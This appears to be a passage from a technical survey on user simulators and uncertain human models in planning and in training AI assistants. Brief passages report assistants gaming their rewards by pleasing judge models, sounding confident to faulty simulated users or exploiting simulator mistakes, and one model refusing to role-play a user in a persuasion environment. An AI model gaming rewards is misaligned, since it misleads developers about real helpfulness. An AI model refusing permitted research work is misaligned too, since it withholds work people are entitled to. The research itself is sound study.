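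| Test user | Untrained | Role-player | Real openings | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Proxy human | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because cooperative users raise every assistant's score. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored highest in every row, even with role-players it had not encountered in training. The assistant trained with the plain role-player matched it only when tested with that same role-player, and was almost ten points behind with the proxy human.

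Earlier studies usually tested an assistant with the simulator that had trained it. For the plain role-player, such a test would have shown a 20-point gain, from 68.5 to 88.5, but people noticed no gain. Even the proxy human showed a gain of about 12 points. The judges' scoring may partly explain the difference, because the same kind of score served as the training reward, and an assistant that learns to produce what the judges score highly will score well with any user. The tasks also differed. The table correctly predicted which of the two trained assistants people would prefer, but it wrongly indicated that the weaker one had improved.

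Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with the role-player with real openings. The gap between their scores stayed about the same at every conversation length when that role-player was the test user. With the fine-tuned simulator as the test user, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, and the gap widened because the one trained with the role-player declined faster. Suh and colleagues compare this to the compounding errors that follow distribution shift. However, they averaged the scores separately for conversations of each length, and simulated users may carry on longer when the replies have been poor, so part of the decline may reflect which conversations last. In the human study, the better assistant's win rate also tended to rise in later turns, but the estimates for single turns are imprecise.

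Suh and colleagues tried two newer, more capable models in the role-player with personas. Assistants trained against it beat the untrained one 60.0% of the time with a 14-billion-parameter model and 63.3% with a 32-billion one, compared with 61.3% for the original model. Assistants trained against fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time. The researchers conclude that greater size improved results only for the fine-tuned simulator. They suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without behaving more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns real users' messages more accurately.

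Two results weaken this contrast slightly. The fine-tuned simulator's improvement came almost entirely between 14 and 32 billion parameters. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter role-player also beat the one trained with the newer 14-billion-parameter role-player in 53.3% of direct comparisons, and the margin of error of 2.7 points just excludes an even split.

### Users who make the task too easy

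The role-players' main fault seems to be that they are too easy to help. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates on τ-bench, which tests an agent on customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. The agent can look up and change records, and an automatic check compares the final database with the expected one. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. With two small models that had no special training as users, the rate was about 48%.

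An invented example shows how an easy user can lead to a bad plan. Suppose a suitable answer earns 10 and an unsuitable one earns 0. The assistant cannot tell whether a request leaves out something important. If it does, an immediate answer is suitable only half the time. A clarifying question costs 1 and always brings out what is missing, so asking first earns 9. If a share $q$ of users give complete requests, answering at once earns

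$$10q + 5(1-q) = 5 + 5q$$

which beats asking only if $q$ is above 0.8. With simulated users who give complete requests 95% of the time, the best response is never to ask, and its predicted value is 9.75. If only half of real requests are complete, that plan earns 7.5, while asking would earn 9. The opposite error is less serious. Asking unnecessarily can never lose more than 1, but failing to ask can lose up to 4. As with courtesy at the doorway, overestimating people's cooperation is the more expensive mistake.

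Much of the evidence about how simulated customers behave comes from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators interacting with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The table shows the share of messages from people and from GPT-4o, an older model, that had certain features.

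| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number. The person playing the customer typed only the name and postcode, and later said they were not sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said at once that it did not remember the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. It finished in three turns, compared with eight for the person. In another task, the agent found the wrong flight booking. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", whereas GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else for the agent to do.

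Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index, from 0 to 100, of how closely simulators resemble people. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and fine-tuning on human conversations did not always make a simulator realistic either. UserLM-8B, which learned to write users' messages from WildChat, scored only 62.0. It packed almost twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers into each message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Suh and colleagues found that similar training worked in open-ended chat, but they expect their simulator to struggle with τ-bench's long, detailed instructions. A simulator that resembles people in one setting may therefore be a poor human model in another.

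Telling a model to behave more like a person did not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

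These measurements come from real conversations, but the customers were paid participants in the United States following written instructions. They did not actually have a broken air purifier or any money at stake, which may have made them more patient than real customers, or less persistent. The researchers used a language model to reject poor-quality sessions. When an author checked 51 sessions by hand, the model had rejected 6 of the 40 that the author considered acceptable. Most of the behaviour counts rely on matching words and phrases, so they cannot show whether a frustrated message was a reaction to a particular mistake.

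The MIMESIS paper reports 63.6% success with people, the same figure as Zhou and colleagues, and the other human reference values in the two papers also match. Phan and colleagues probably reused the earlier human records, which came from conversations with GPT-5.2, but they describe their own fixed agent as GPT-5.5. If so, some of the difference they report between real and simulated users comes from a better agent. Zhou and colleagues held the agent constant and still found a large gap, with success rising from 63.6% with people to as much as 77.8% with simulated users.

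### When the reward is wrong too

Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the cases that the automatic check had marked as failures. In 33% of the cases that the check had marked as successes, they said the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. Some disagreement is reasonable, since a customer may be happy with a refund that breaks the company's rules. But an agent trained on the automatic check would receive no reward for many conversations that satisfied the customer, even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like real ones.

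Using a judge model instead of the automatic check replaces one kind of error with another. GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale and overestimated how willing people would be to use the agent again. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

Errors in the simulator and the reward can reinforce each other. Wang and colleagues describe simulated users who accept a wrong answer or reveal the right one, which the simulator is given. An assistant can then earn the reward by sounding confident or by waiting for the user to reveal the answer.

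To address this, they calibrate the simulator by fine-tuning it on recorded conversations before training the assistant. They tested this with a 4-billion-parameter assistant on two tasks. In one, the assistant helps a user edit a document and is scored on how closely the final wording matches a target text. In the other, it solves mathematics problems through conversation.

| Assistant's training | Editing score | Mathematics, correct |
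|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

In editing, training with the uncalibrated simulator made the assistant worse than no training at all, and calibrating the simulator fixed this. In mathematics, the difference between the two simulators was small compared with the variation across three training runs. Wang and colleagues describe calibration as matching human behaviour, but their recorded conversations came from a much larger language model playing the user. The experiment therefore shows that a simulator's behaviour can determine whether training helps or harms the assistant, but not that the calibrated simulator behaved more like people.

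### How MIMESIS learns to play a user

Phan and colleagues built MIMESIS, a user simulator in versions of 4 and 9 billion parameters, to make simulated users more realistic. They trained it in several stages:

1. The model learned to predict the next human message from 21.2 million examples drawn from 62 collections of conversations.
2. It then learned from 2,155 conversations in which users had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. MIMESIS writes a private thought of this kind before each message, and the agent sees only the message.
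3. Reinforcement learning rewarded it on 23 simulation tasks and on a further task that required realistic but difficult behaviour.

For the last task, the researchers listed 13 behaviours with help from GPT-5.6. These include judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, adding requirements after the work has begun, refusing to answer a question and contradicting an earlier statement. MIMESIS received a higher reward if it showed the assigned behaviour at a suitable moment, sounded natural and kept to the facts of the scenario. A third of the examples had no assigned behaviour, to keep the model from always being difficult.

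To test whether MIMESIS makes tasks as hard as people do, the researchers grouped the τ-bench tasks by difficulty, measured the gap between the agent's success rates with real and simulated users in each group, and averaged the gaps. This way, being too easy on some tasks and too hard on others doesn't cancel out. The average gap was 6.9 percentage points for the larger version of MIMESIS and 18.8 when GPT-5.5 simulated the user. By the same measure, groups of people differ from each other by about 8 points. This would be an excellent result for MIMESIS if the agent was the same throughout. But if the agent was GPT-5.2 with real users and the stronger GPT-5.5 with simulated ones, similar success rates would mean that MIMESIS is harder to help than real people are.

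Other results were mixed. A judge model could still tell MIMESIS's conversations from human ones about 89% of the time, though it detected the other simulators even more often. In one shopping task, the instructions describe a private person reluctant to share information. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5 gave the details at once, while the larger MIMESIS model kept refusing and finally asked for a transfer. Training a simulator to show difficult behaviour can make it too difficult instead of too cooperative.

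### What other simulators can test

Phan and colleagues then froze MIMESIS and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter agent. For comparison, they trained another copy with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both agents in eight environments, three of them new to the agents, with nine simulators that neither had trained with. The untrained agent scored about 18.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5 and 29.5 for the one trained with MIMESIS. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher than the GPT-5.5-trained agent with all nine simulators.

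Using the simulator's private thoughts raised the result further, to 31.1. After each reply, a coaching model read what the simulated user thought and said next, then wrote a note on how to improve the reply. Training gave extra weight to the words the agent would have been more likely to use if it had read the note first. Because the thoughts are simulated, if MIMESIS is wrong about what bothers people, the coach's notes can carry that error into the agent's training.

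Claude Opus 5, one of the nine simulators, refused to play the user in an environment where the agent tries to change the user's mind. The software replaced each refusal with a stock reply and a reward of zero, so every agent paired with Claude scored zero there.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the gains carry over to people. In the study by Suh and colleagues, too, the assistant with the more realistic training partner did better with unfamiliar simulators, and people preferred it. The assistant trained with the plain role-player also gained at least 11.9 points with every simulator, but people showed no preference for it over the untrained one. The scores with the nine simulators are therefore reasonable evidence that MIMESIS is a better training partner than GPT-5.5, but weak evidence about how much either agent would help a person. Simulators from different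 companies may also share faults, such as excessive cooperation, that agreement among them would not reveal.

A simulator that is accurate at the start of training may not stay accurate. Suh and colleagues point out that their fine-tuned simulator learned how people respond to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As the assistant changes, it produces conversations unlike any in the simulator's training data, and it can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes in them. They suggest starting each practice conversation from a point in a real one and simulating only the next few turns. This would limit the build-up of errors, but an assistant that never practises beyond a few turns may not learn to ask a question whose benefit comes later. Another option is to release the assistant from time to time, record how people respond and retrain the simulator. This again requires collecting data from people, which simulation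 was meant to avoid, and as in the merging robot example, the data contain no responses to things the assistant never tries.

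## Planning when the human model is in doubt

A designer who cannot obtain an accurate human model can still choose a plan that allows for the model's errors. The plan may not be a best response to the real person, but each method below offers a weaker guarantee that depends on an assumption about how the model might be wrong.

### Keeping a belief over several models

The machine can keep several human models, give each a probability, and update the probabilities whenever the person acts. Suppose the robot meets the same person at the doorway many times, with a reward of 10 for getting through, −10 for a collision and −1 for waiting. The robot has one model of a courteous person, who gives way 80% of the time, and one of a pushy person, who gives way 20% of the time. It considers the two models equally likely, so it predicts a 50% chance that the person gives way. Going would earn 0 on average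 and waiting earns −1, so the robot goes.

The person pushes on. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's probability by the chance that the model gave to this action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P(\text{courteous} \mid \text{pushed on}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.2$$

The predicted chance that the person gives way falls to $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$. The expected reward for going is now −3.6, so the robot waits at the next meeting.

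In this example the robot sees the person's choice whatever the robot does. If the robot's actions affect what it can learn, it has to solve a POMDP, where an action can be worth taking for the information it provides. The resulting plan earns the highest average reward if people are drawn from the models according to the starting probabilities, but it may do badly with some of them.

If the correct model starts with probability $w$, the combined prediction gives the person's whole record at least $w$ times the probability that the correct model gives it. Its total cross-entropy is therefore at most $-\ln w$ higher than the correct model's. With two models that start out equally likely, the difference is at most 0.69 nats, however many meetings there are.

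Both guarantees fail if none of the models is right. The person in the earlier example pushes on only when carrying boxes, and so gives way 70% of the time, but neither model includes boxes. After 20 meetings, the person has given way 14 times and pushed on 6. Each of the 14 multiplied the odds on the courteous model by four and each of the 6 divided them by four, so the odds are $4^8$, or 65,536 to 1. The robot is almost certain of a wrong model. It expects to earn 6 per meeting but earns 4. A robot that took account of the boxes would earn 6.7.

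One remedy is to consider many more models. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use a probability distribution over all possible human policies:

$$p(\pi_H) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi_H)}$$

Here $J(\pi_H)$ is the person's expected total reward from following $\pi_H$. The ordinary Boltzmann model applies the exponential to each choice separately, so it cannot learn a habit. If someone walks to work by route A four days in a row even though route B is shorter, the model still predicts route B on the fifth day. The policy distribution assumes that the person has settled on one way of behaving, so it predicts route A.

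How quickly the prediction changes depends on a setting that represents how consistent people are likely to be. For example, a person might be able to go left or right round an obstacle, with both ways equally good. With the setting that Laidlaw and Dragan used in their kitchen experiments, seeing the person go left once would raise the predicted chance of their going left again from 50% to 86%, and seeing it twice would raise it to 92%.

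No computer can list every policy, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to turn random numbers into policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another. They then simulate thousands of games with these policies and train a second network to predict the next action from the game so far, which approximates the Bayesian update. The method requires knowledge of the person's reward but no recordings of people.

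On recordings of real players in three Overcooked kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted no better than chance, while the policy distribution did almost as well as a clone trained on recordings from the same kitchens. Agents trained with the policy distribution also worked better with a proxy human than agents trained with the Boltzmann model. Giving the policy-distribution agents a memory of the partner's earlier actions made little difference, even though that memory would let them adapt. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with a memory are hard to train. The benefit of the policy distribution may also have come from training with a wider range of partners.

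### Partners who change strategy

Near-certainty about a person is a disadvantage when their behavior changes. If the person from the last example starts pushing on every time, the robot with odds of 65,536 to 1 has nine more collisions before it starts waiting.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) deals with this using an algorithm called fixed share. The agent, TALENTS, first sorts the recorded games of simulated cooks into groups with similar strategies. It then learns how to work with each group, and uses fixed share to decide which group a new partner resembles. With $K$ groups, the weight $w_k$ of group $k$ changes in two steps:

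$$\tilde w_k \propto w_k\, \hat\pi_k(h \mid s)^{\eta}, \qquad w_k' = (1-\sigma)\,\tilde w_k + \frac{\sigma}{K}$$

With $\eta = 1$, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step takes a share $\sigma$ of the total weight and divides it equally among the $K$ groups, so no group's weight ever falls below $\sigma/K$. At the doorway, with two models and $\sigma = 5\%$, the robot would start waiting after at most three collisions. The drawback is that the robot can never be quite certain of a person who does not change.

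A theoretical bound limits how much worse the fixed share algorithm can do than the best sequence of groups chosen in hindsight. The paper concludes from this that with an unfamiliar partner, the agent does no worse than the best response to the most similar strategy from training. But the algorithm's losses are prediction errors, so the bound does not apply to reward.

The researchers tested TALENTS with 119 people in a harder version of Overcooked. Each person played in one of three kitchens with three different agents. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both GAMMA, an agent trained with partners produced by a generative model, and an agent trained as a best response to a population of partners. The results are encouraging for an agent trained without human data, but the researchers slowed the agents to human speed and excluded inactive players. The reported statistics imply that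 the comparison of scores covered about 86 people.

A correct belief is useful only if the agent acts on it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies a cooking agent that uses a language model to choose its next job, such as washing plates. The agent keeps a belief about which job its partner is doing. If that belief is confident and stable but the partner does something unlikely under it, the agent stops and chooses again.

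Goel and colleagues compared the new agent, which revises its beliefs during a job, with ProAgent, a similar agent that does not. In an open kitchen, both identified the partner's job correctly about 78% of the time. Even when they were correct, ProAgent chose an unsuitable job in 41% of decisions and the new agent in 20%. With one group of partners, stopping to choose again every ten steps scored about the same as the new agent, 1,490 against 1,533, but required 43 interruptions per game instead of two.

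ProAgent modelled its partner correctly here, so its mistake was in planning. The belief update does not make up for a weak planner. TALENTS, which learned by reinforcement learning, outscored the new agent in six of nine settings. The new agent can recognise only jobs on a fixed list, and it was tested only with simulated partners.

### Losing confidence after a surprise

If none of the models fits, the machine can at least notice that its predictions are failing. Fisac and colleagues, who read the Boltzmann coefficient $\beta$ as confidence in the model, update it by Bayes' rule:

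$$b'(\beta) \propto b(\beta)\,\hat\pi_H(h \mid s;\beta)$$

Suppose a person can step towards their presumed goal or away from it, and the step towards it is worth one unit more. The robot considers two equally likely values of $\beta$, 0.05 and 5. Under the low value, the probability of a step towards the goal is 51%, and under the high value it is 99%, so the robot predicts such a step with a probability of 75%. If the person steps away, the probability of the low value rises to almost 99% and the prediction falls to 52%. The person must then take seven steps towards the goal before the high value becomes more likely than the low one. The robot therefore loses confidence quickly and regains it slowly, which is sensible when a collision is worse than a delay.

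A low $\beta$ spreads the predictions out but does not indicate where the person is going. Fisac and colleagues' drone therefore leaves more room. It rejects any point on its path where the predicted chance of a collision exceeds 1%, after allowing for its own steering errors.

They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them beside a simulated drone, comparing the adaptive robot with two whose $\beta$ was fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the adaptive robot arrived sooner than the other two and almost always kept a safe distance, while the others came closer. When people headed for a goal missing from the robot's list, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

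The replayed walkers could not react to the drone, and the model assumes that people do not react. That assumption suits a small drone that keeps out of the way, but not a robot sharing a doorway with people. A path that meets the 1% limit can also carry a total risk above 1%, because the planner, for speed, counts only the risk at the most dangerous moment. If ten moments each carried an independent 1% risk, the total would be nearly 10%. Fisac and colleagues reply that the risks at different moments are correlated and that the drone keeps replanning.

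Bobu and colleagues use the same update to detect when a person's goal is missing from the robot's list. The robot keeps a joint belief over goals and values of $\beta$, and a low $\beta$ for every goal suggests that the right one is missing. If the list is long, the robot may need many varied corrections before no single goal fits them all.

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, extend the method to a neural network that predicts how another car will steer and accelerate. As confidence falls, the predicted range widens, up to almost six times. They use this range to compute every position the other car could reach in the next three seconds, and the robot car brakes if its path enters that region.

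In one test, a driver made an unexpected U-turn from the right-hand lane as the robot approached at 21 metres per second. With the confidence estimate, the robot detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and braked gently. Without it, the robot detected the danger at 10 metres and crashed, because it needs 22 metres to stop even under its hardest braking. When a driver ran a stop sign, the robot again crashed only without the estimate.

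Nakamura and Bansal picked these two cases because the network was likely to fail on them, and used the same cases to tune the lower limit on confidence by hand. The results do not show how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. The assurance also covers only drivers who stay within the chosen range. That range is the central 7.5% of the predicted distribution for each control at full confidence, and still only about 41% of the original distribution at the lowest confidence. However, the calculation does allow the driver to hold an extreme value for the full three seconds.

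### Planning for the worst person in a set

A more cautious designer can specify a set of human policies and choose the plan that does best against the worst of them. The result is a robust MDP. Let $\mathcal{U}(s)$ be the set of probability distributions over the person's actions that the designer considers possible in state $s$. The Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}(s)} \sum_h p(h)\Big[ r(s,a,h) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,h)\,V(s') \Big]$$

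Value iteration still converges because taking a minimum, like taking a maximum, cannot widen the gap between two value estimates. If the real person's behaviour lies in the set in every state, the plan's expected return from state $s$ is at least the predicted value $V(s)$, so the optimizer's curse no longer applies.

In the doorway example, waiting is always worth 9, and going is worthwhile only if the person gives way at least 91.6% of the time. Suppose the best estimate is 95%, but anything from 85% to 98% is possible. Going is worth 9.42 at the estimate but only 8.09 in the worst case, so the robust robot waits. Waiting is worth 0.78 less than going if the true figure is 98%, and 0.91 more if it is 85%.

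More data can shrink the set. If the estimate stays at 95% and the set extends two standard errors on either side, the robot needs data from 165 encounters before it goes. But it may never get this data, because the person at this doorway always walks through when the robot waits, so the robot learns nothing about whether they would have given way.

The equation also allows a different worst case in each state. A robot that passes through ten doorways plans for someone who is as rude as possible at all ten, even if the errors in its estimates are independent and unlikely to coincide. The robot also assumes that the person can adapt their rudeness to its action. Linking the worst cases across states would be more realistic, but a single Bellman equation could then no longer solve the problem.

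The hardest part is choosing the set. Dann and colleagues point out that robust methods often need a set specified in advance, and a learned model does not supply one. A margin of error around the estimate covers estimation error but not misspecification, because a model that ignores the boxes can give a narrow range around 70% that is wrong in every encounter. A set that includes everything the person could physically do would cover both, but Nakamura and Bansal consider such predictions overly conservative. For example, a car that allowed for every possible swerve would rarely get past another car.

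### Training with many partners

Rather than planning for the worst person, a designer can train an agent with a varied population of simulated partners. In each practice game, the training program draws a partner $k$ with probability $w_k$, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_k w_k\, V^{\pi}_k$$

where $V^{\pi}_k$ is the value of policy $\pi$ with partner $k$. The ideal result does best on average over the population. It can still fail with some partners. At the repeated doorway, a robot without a memory that trains with equal numbers of 80% and 20% partners learns to go every time, because that averages 0 rather than −1. It earns 6 per meeting with the first kind and loses 6 with the second. With a memory, it could learn to tell them apart, as the robot with an explicit belief does.

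No single partner in the population has to resemble the real person, but the population as a whole must prepare the agent to work with that person. According to Laidlaw and Dragan, the population is hard to choose because too little variety leaves the agent unprepared for people, and too much includes partners the agent cannot cooperate with.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* compares three populations of agents. The first consists of self-play agents saved at different stages of training, so their skill varies. Agents in the second are also rewarded for behaving differently from each other. In the third, each agent has its own preferences for certain jobs. The table shows average scores with 12 unfamiliar partners, all of the third kind.

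| Training population | Ring: TALENTS | Ring: plain best response | Forced Coordination: TALENTS | Forced Coordination: plain best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied skill | 596 | 289 | 34 | 56 |
| Rewarded for difference | 568 | 336 | 37 | 50 |
| Varied preferences | 648 | 640 | 57 | 79 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the best response trained with the last population almost matched TALENTS, although it had no separate way to identify its partner. Training with suitable partners helped nearly as much there as the ability to adapt. However, this best response had an advantage because its training partners were the same kind as the test partners.

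In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone, the plain best response won with every population. The researchers think TALENTS rarely earned a reward to learn from because it practised with too many incompetent partners. Its training program made this worse by choosing difficult partners more often.

### Improving the model where the plan needs it

The methods so far take the model's errors as given. A designer can instead reduce the errors that affect the plan by alternating between planning, recording how people respond and refitting the model. Adding the new records to the old ones, as DAgger does for clones, keeps the model from losing accuracy in earlier situations. With on-policy data alone, the machine can get stuck as the merging robot did, so it also needs to try actions that look bad under its current model.

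Random trials are one way to do this. Dann and colleagues propose a more directed search. They look for a model $\hat P$ that gives every policy nearly the right value:

$$\min_{\hat P} \max_{\pi} \left| V^{\pi} - \hat V^{\pi} \right|$$

If the largest gap is $\Delta$, the plan computed from the model loses at most $2\Delta$. The proof uses the same three-part split as the earlier bound on a plan's loss.

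The researchers define a second decision process to find the policy that exposes the worst gap. It has the same transitions as the real world, but the reward at each step is the model's prediction error. A policy that earns a high reward therefore leads to situations where the model is wrong. The researchers collect data there, retrain the model and repeat. They prove that, if values change smoothly from state to state, the largest possible reward in the second process limits the gap in the first.

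The method was tested on simulated machines such as a pendulum and a hopping robot. In the sensitive regions, where small errors matter most, prediction error fell by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. For the pendulum, error in the sensitive region fell from 0.178 to 0.081 while the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so the model became less accurate where accuracy mattered less. The comparison was uneven because the ordinary model had only the initial data, which contained few examples from the sensitive regions.

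A second test gave both methods a million steps in the real task. Policies trained entirely inside the new simulators came close to the best possible reward in all four tasks. Policies trained inside the ordinary simulators failed in three, even though the data for those simulators came from an agent seeking reward. The methods differed in both how they collected data and how they fitted the model, so the test cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

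None of these tasks involved a person. A million meetings with people at a doorway, at one a minute, would take almost two years. An agent that seeks out its model's errors would also keep provoking people in the situations where its model predicts them worst. The designer would need to limit which experiments the agent may try.

Fitting the model for planning cannot make up for a model family that is too narrow. In the merging example, the robot's model has a single probability $q$ that drivers make room. Merging early is really worth 7.2, cutting in late 3 and merging behind 4, but the model's values for the first two are $8q$ and $10q$. The largest error is smallest when $q$ is 57%. Cutting in late then has the highest value in the model, 5.7, so the robot chooses the worst of the three manoeuvres. The guarantee still holds, since the loss of 4.2 is below twice the largest error of 2.7,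 but it is too weak to rule out the worst choice.

If the machine already has an accurate human model that takes a lot of computation to run, it can reserve that model for situations where better predictions would improve its plan. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021) simulate a car that switches to a complex model of the other driver when the estimated gain in reward justifies the extra computing time. The car performed about as well as one that always used the best model. But the complex model itself supplies the estimate of the gain, so the method cannot detect when that model is wrong.

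### Staying close to recorded play

The machine can also limit how far its plan departs from what people do. Let $\tau(a \mid s)$ be the policy of a clone that imitates people in the machine's role, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated value of each action. The planner maximises expected value minus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clone. The solution is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \tau(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

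Suppose people choose the first of two moves 90% of the time, but the second is worth one unit more. The machine plays the second move 23% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 94% of the time with $\lambda = 0.2$. It never plays a move that has zero probability under the clone.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022) applies this approach to a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres and move simultaneously. Players cannot talk ("no-press"), so they have to work out from the moves who is cooperating. The paper describes an earlier agent, DORA, that learned without human data. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version, where both sides compete directly, but it played the full game poorly with anyone except copies of itself. The paper also reports that adding a penalty for departing from a human clone produced an agent that played much better than the clone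 and predicted people's moves at least as well.

The penalty reduces distribution shift by keeping the game near situations in which the human model has data. It does not guarantee that the plan is close to a best response, and a designer has to choose $\lambda$ by trial. The method works best when there are recordings of people playing the machine's role well. Nobody has such recordings for a delivery robot at a doorway, for example. Recordings can also limit the machine. If every recorded driver in the merging task waited, a robot that stayed close to those recordings would wait too.

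### Suggestions that people may reject

An assistant that only gives advice faces the same uncertainty, because it does not know whether the person will follow a suggestion or what they will do if they don't. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) assumes that the person accepts each suggestion with probability $c$ and otherwise follows their own policy. This gives another induced MDP, in which the assistant's actions are suggestions.

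In their example, turning left earns 0.5. Turning right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. Left alone, an inexperienced user turns left and earns 0.5, and would choose at random if they ever reached the second choice. An assistant that always suggests right, the best policy for the task, gives this user an average of

$$0.5\,(1-c) + c^2$$

This is better than no help only if $c$ is above 50%. At $c = 25\%$ it is 0.44, because the user sometimes follows the first suggestion and then ignores the second. If the assistant knows the user's policy and $c$, it can solve the induced MDP. Dieckow and Murena prove that its advice then never makes the user worse off.

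When the planner does not know the human model's parameters, it keeps a belief over their possible values and updates it after every suggestion. Suppose the user follows a suggestion with probability $c$ and otherwise chooses for themselves, picking the suggested action half the time. If $c$ is equally likely to be 80% or 20%, the user takes the suggested action with a probability of 90% or 60%, respectively. If they take it, the probability that $c$ is 80% rises from 50% to only 60%, but if they don't, it falls to 20%. A refusal is stronger evidence because a user who takes the suggested action might have chosen it anyway.

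Dieckow and Murena tested the assistant on simulated users who cross a grid and are drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others. When users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, the assistant that kept a belief about the user did much better than a task-optimal assistant, which suggested the best policy for the task, and matched one that knew the user exactly. When the user moved at random, a behavior its model did not describe, the assistant with the belief did about as well as the task-optimal one. When users became less likely to accept advice with each suggestion, it learned to save its advice for critical moments.

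In the study's tests with wrong parameters, the assistant's performance fell most when it greatly overestimated how often the user accepts advice. Which error is worse depends on the task. In the two-turn example, overestimating acceptance never loses more than 0.06, whereas underestimating it can lose 0.5, because the assistant stops suggesting a route that the user would have followed. All the users were simulated, so the study does not show how real people respond to repeated advice.

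### Which errors each method handles

A designer can often tell what kind of error the human model has from its predictions. If predictions on new records improve as data accumulates, the model needs more data. If they stop improving but a richer model predicts better, the model family is too narrow. If they get worse once the machine starts acting, the plan has led to new situations or the person has changed.

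| Method | Too little data | Behaviour outside the models | A person who changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief over models | Handles it | Can become certain of a wrong model | Handles it if the new behaviour is among the models and the belief can shift |
| Confidence from $\beta$ | Helps a little | Often detects it, without correcting it | Becomes cautious after a surprise |
| Worst case in a set | Handles it, at a cost in reward | Handles it only if the set is wide enough | Handles it if the set contains the new behaviour |
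| Varied partners | Needs little or no human data | Depends on how varied the partners are | Handles it if the agent has practised with partners who change |
| Better data and fitting | Handles it where the plan needs it | Finds a more useful wrong model, at best | Needs fresh data after each change |
| Closeness to human play | Reduces reliance on unfamiliar situations | Limits the damage if people play well | Does not address it |

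None of these methods removes planner error, and most make the planner's task harder. Some also conflict. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids situations it doesn't understand, but it has to visit those situations to improve its model. One compromise is to experiment only where the worst outcome is tolerable. At the doorway, the robot could edge forward, slowly enough that it can still stop, to see whether the person gives way.
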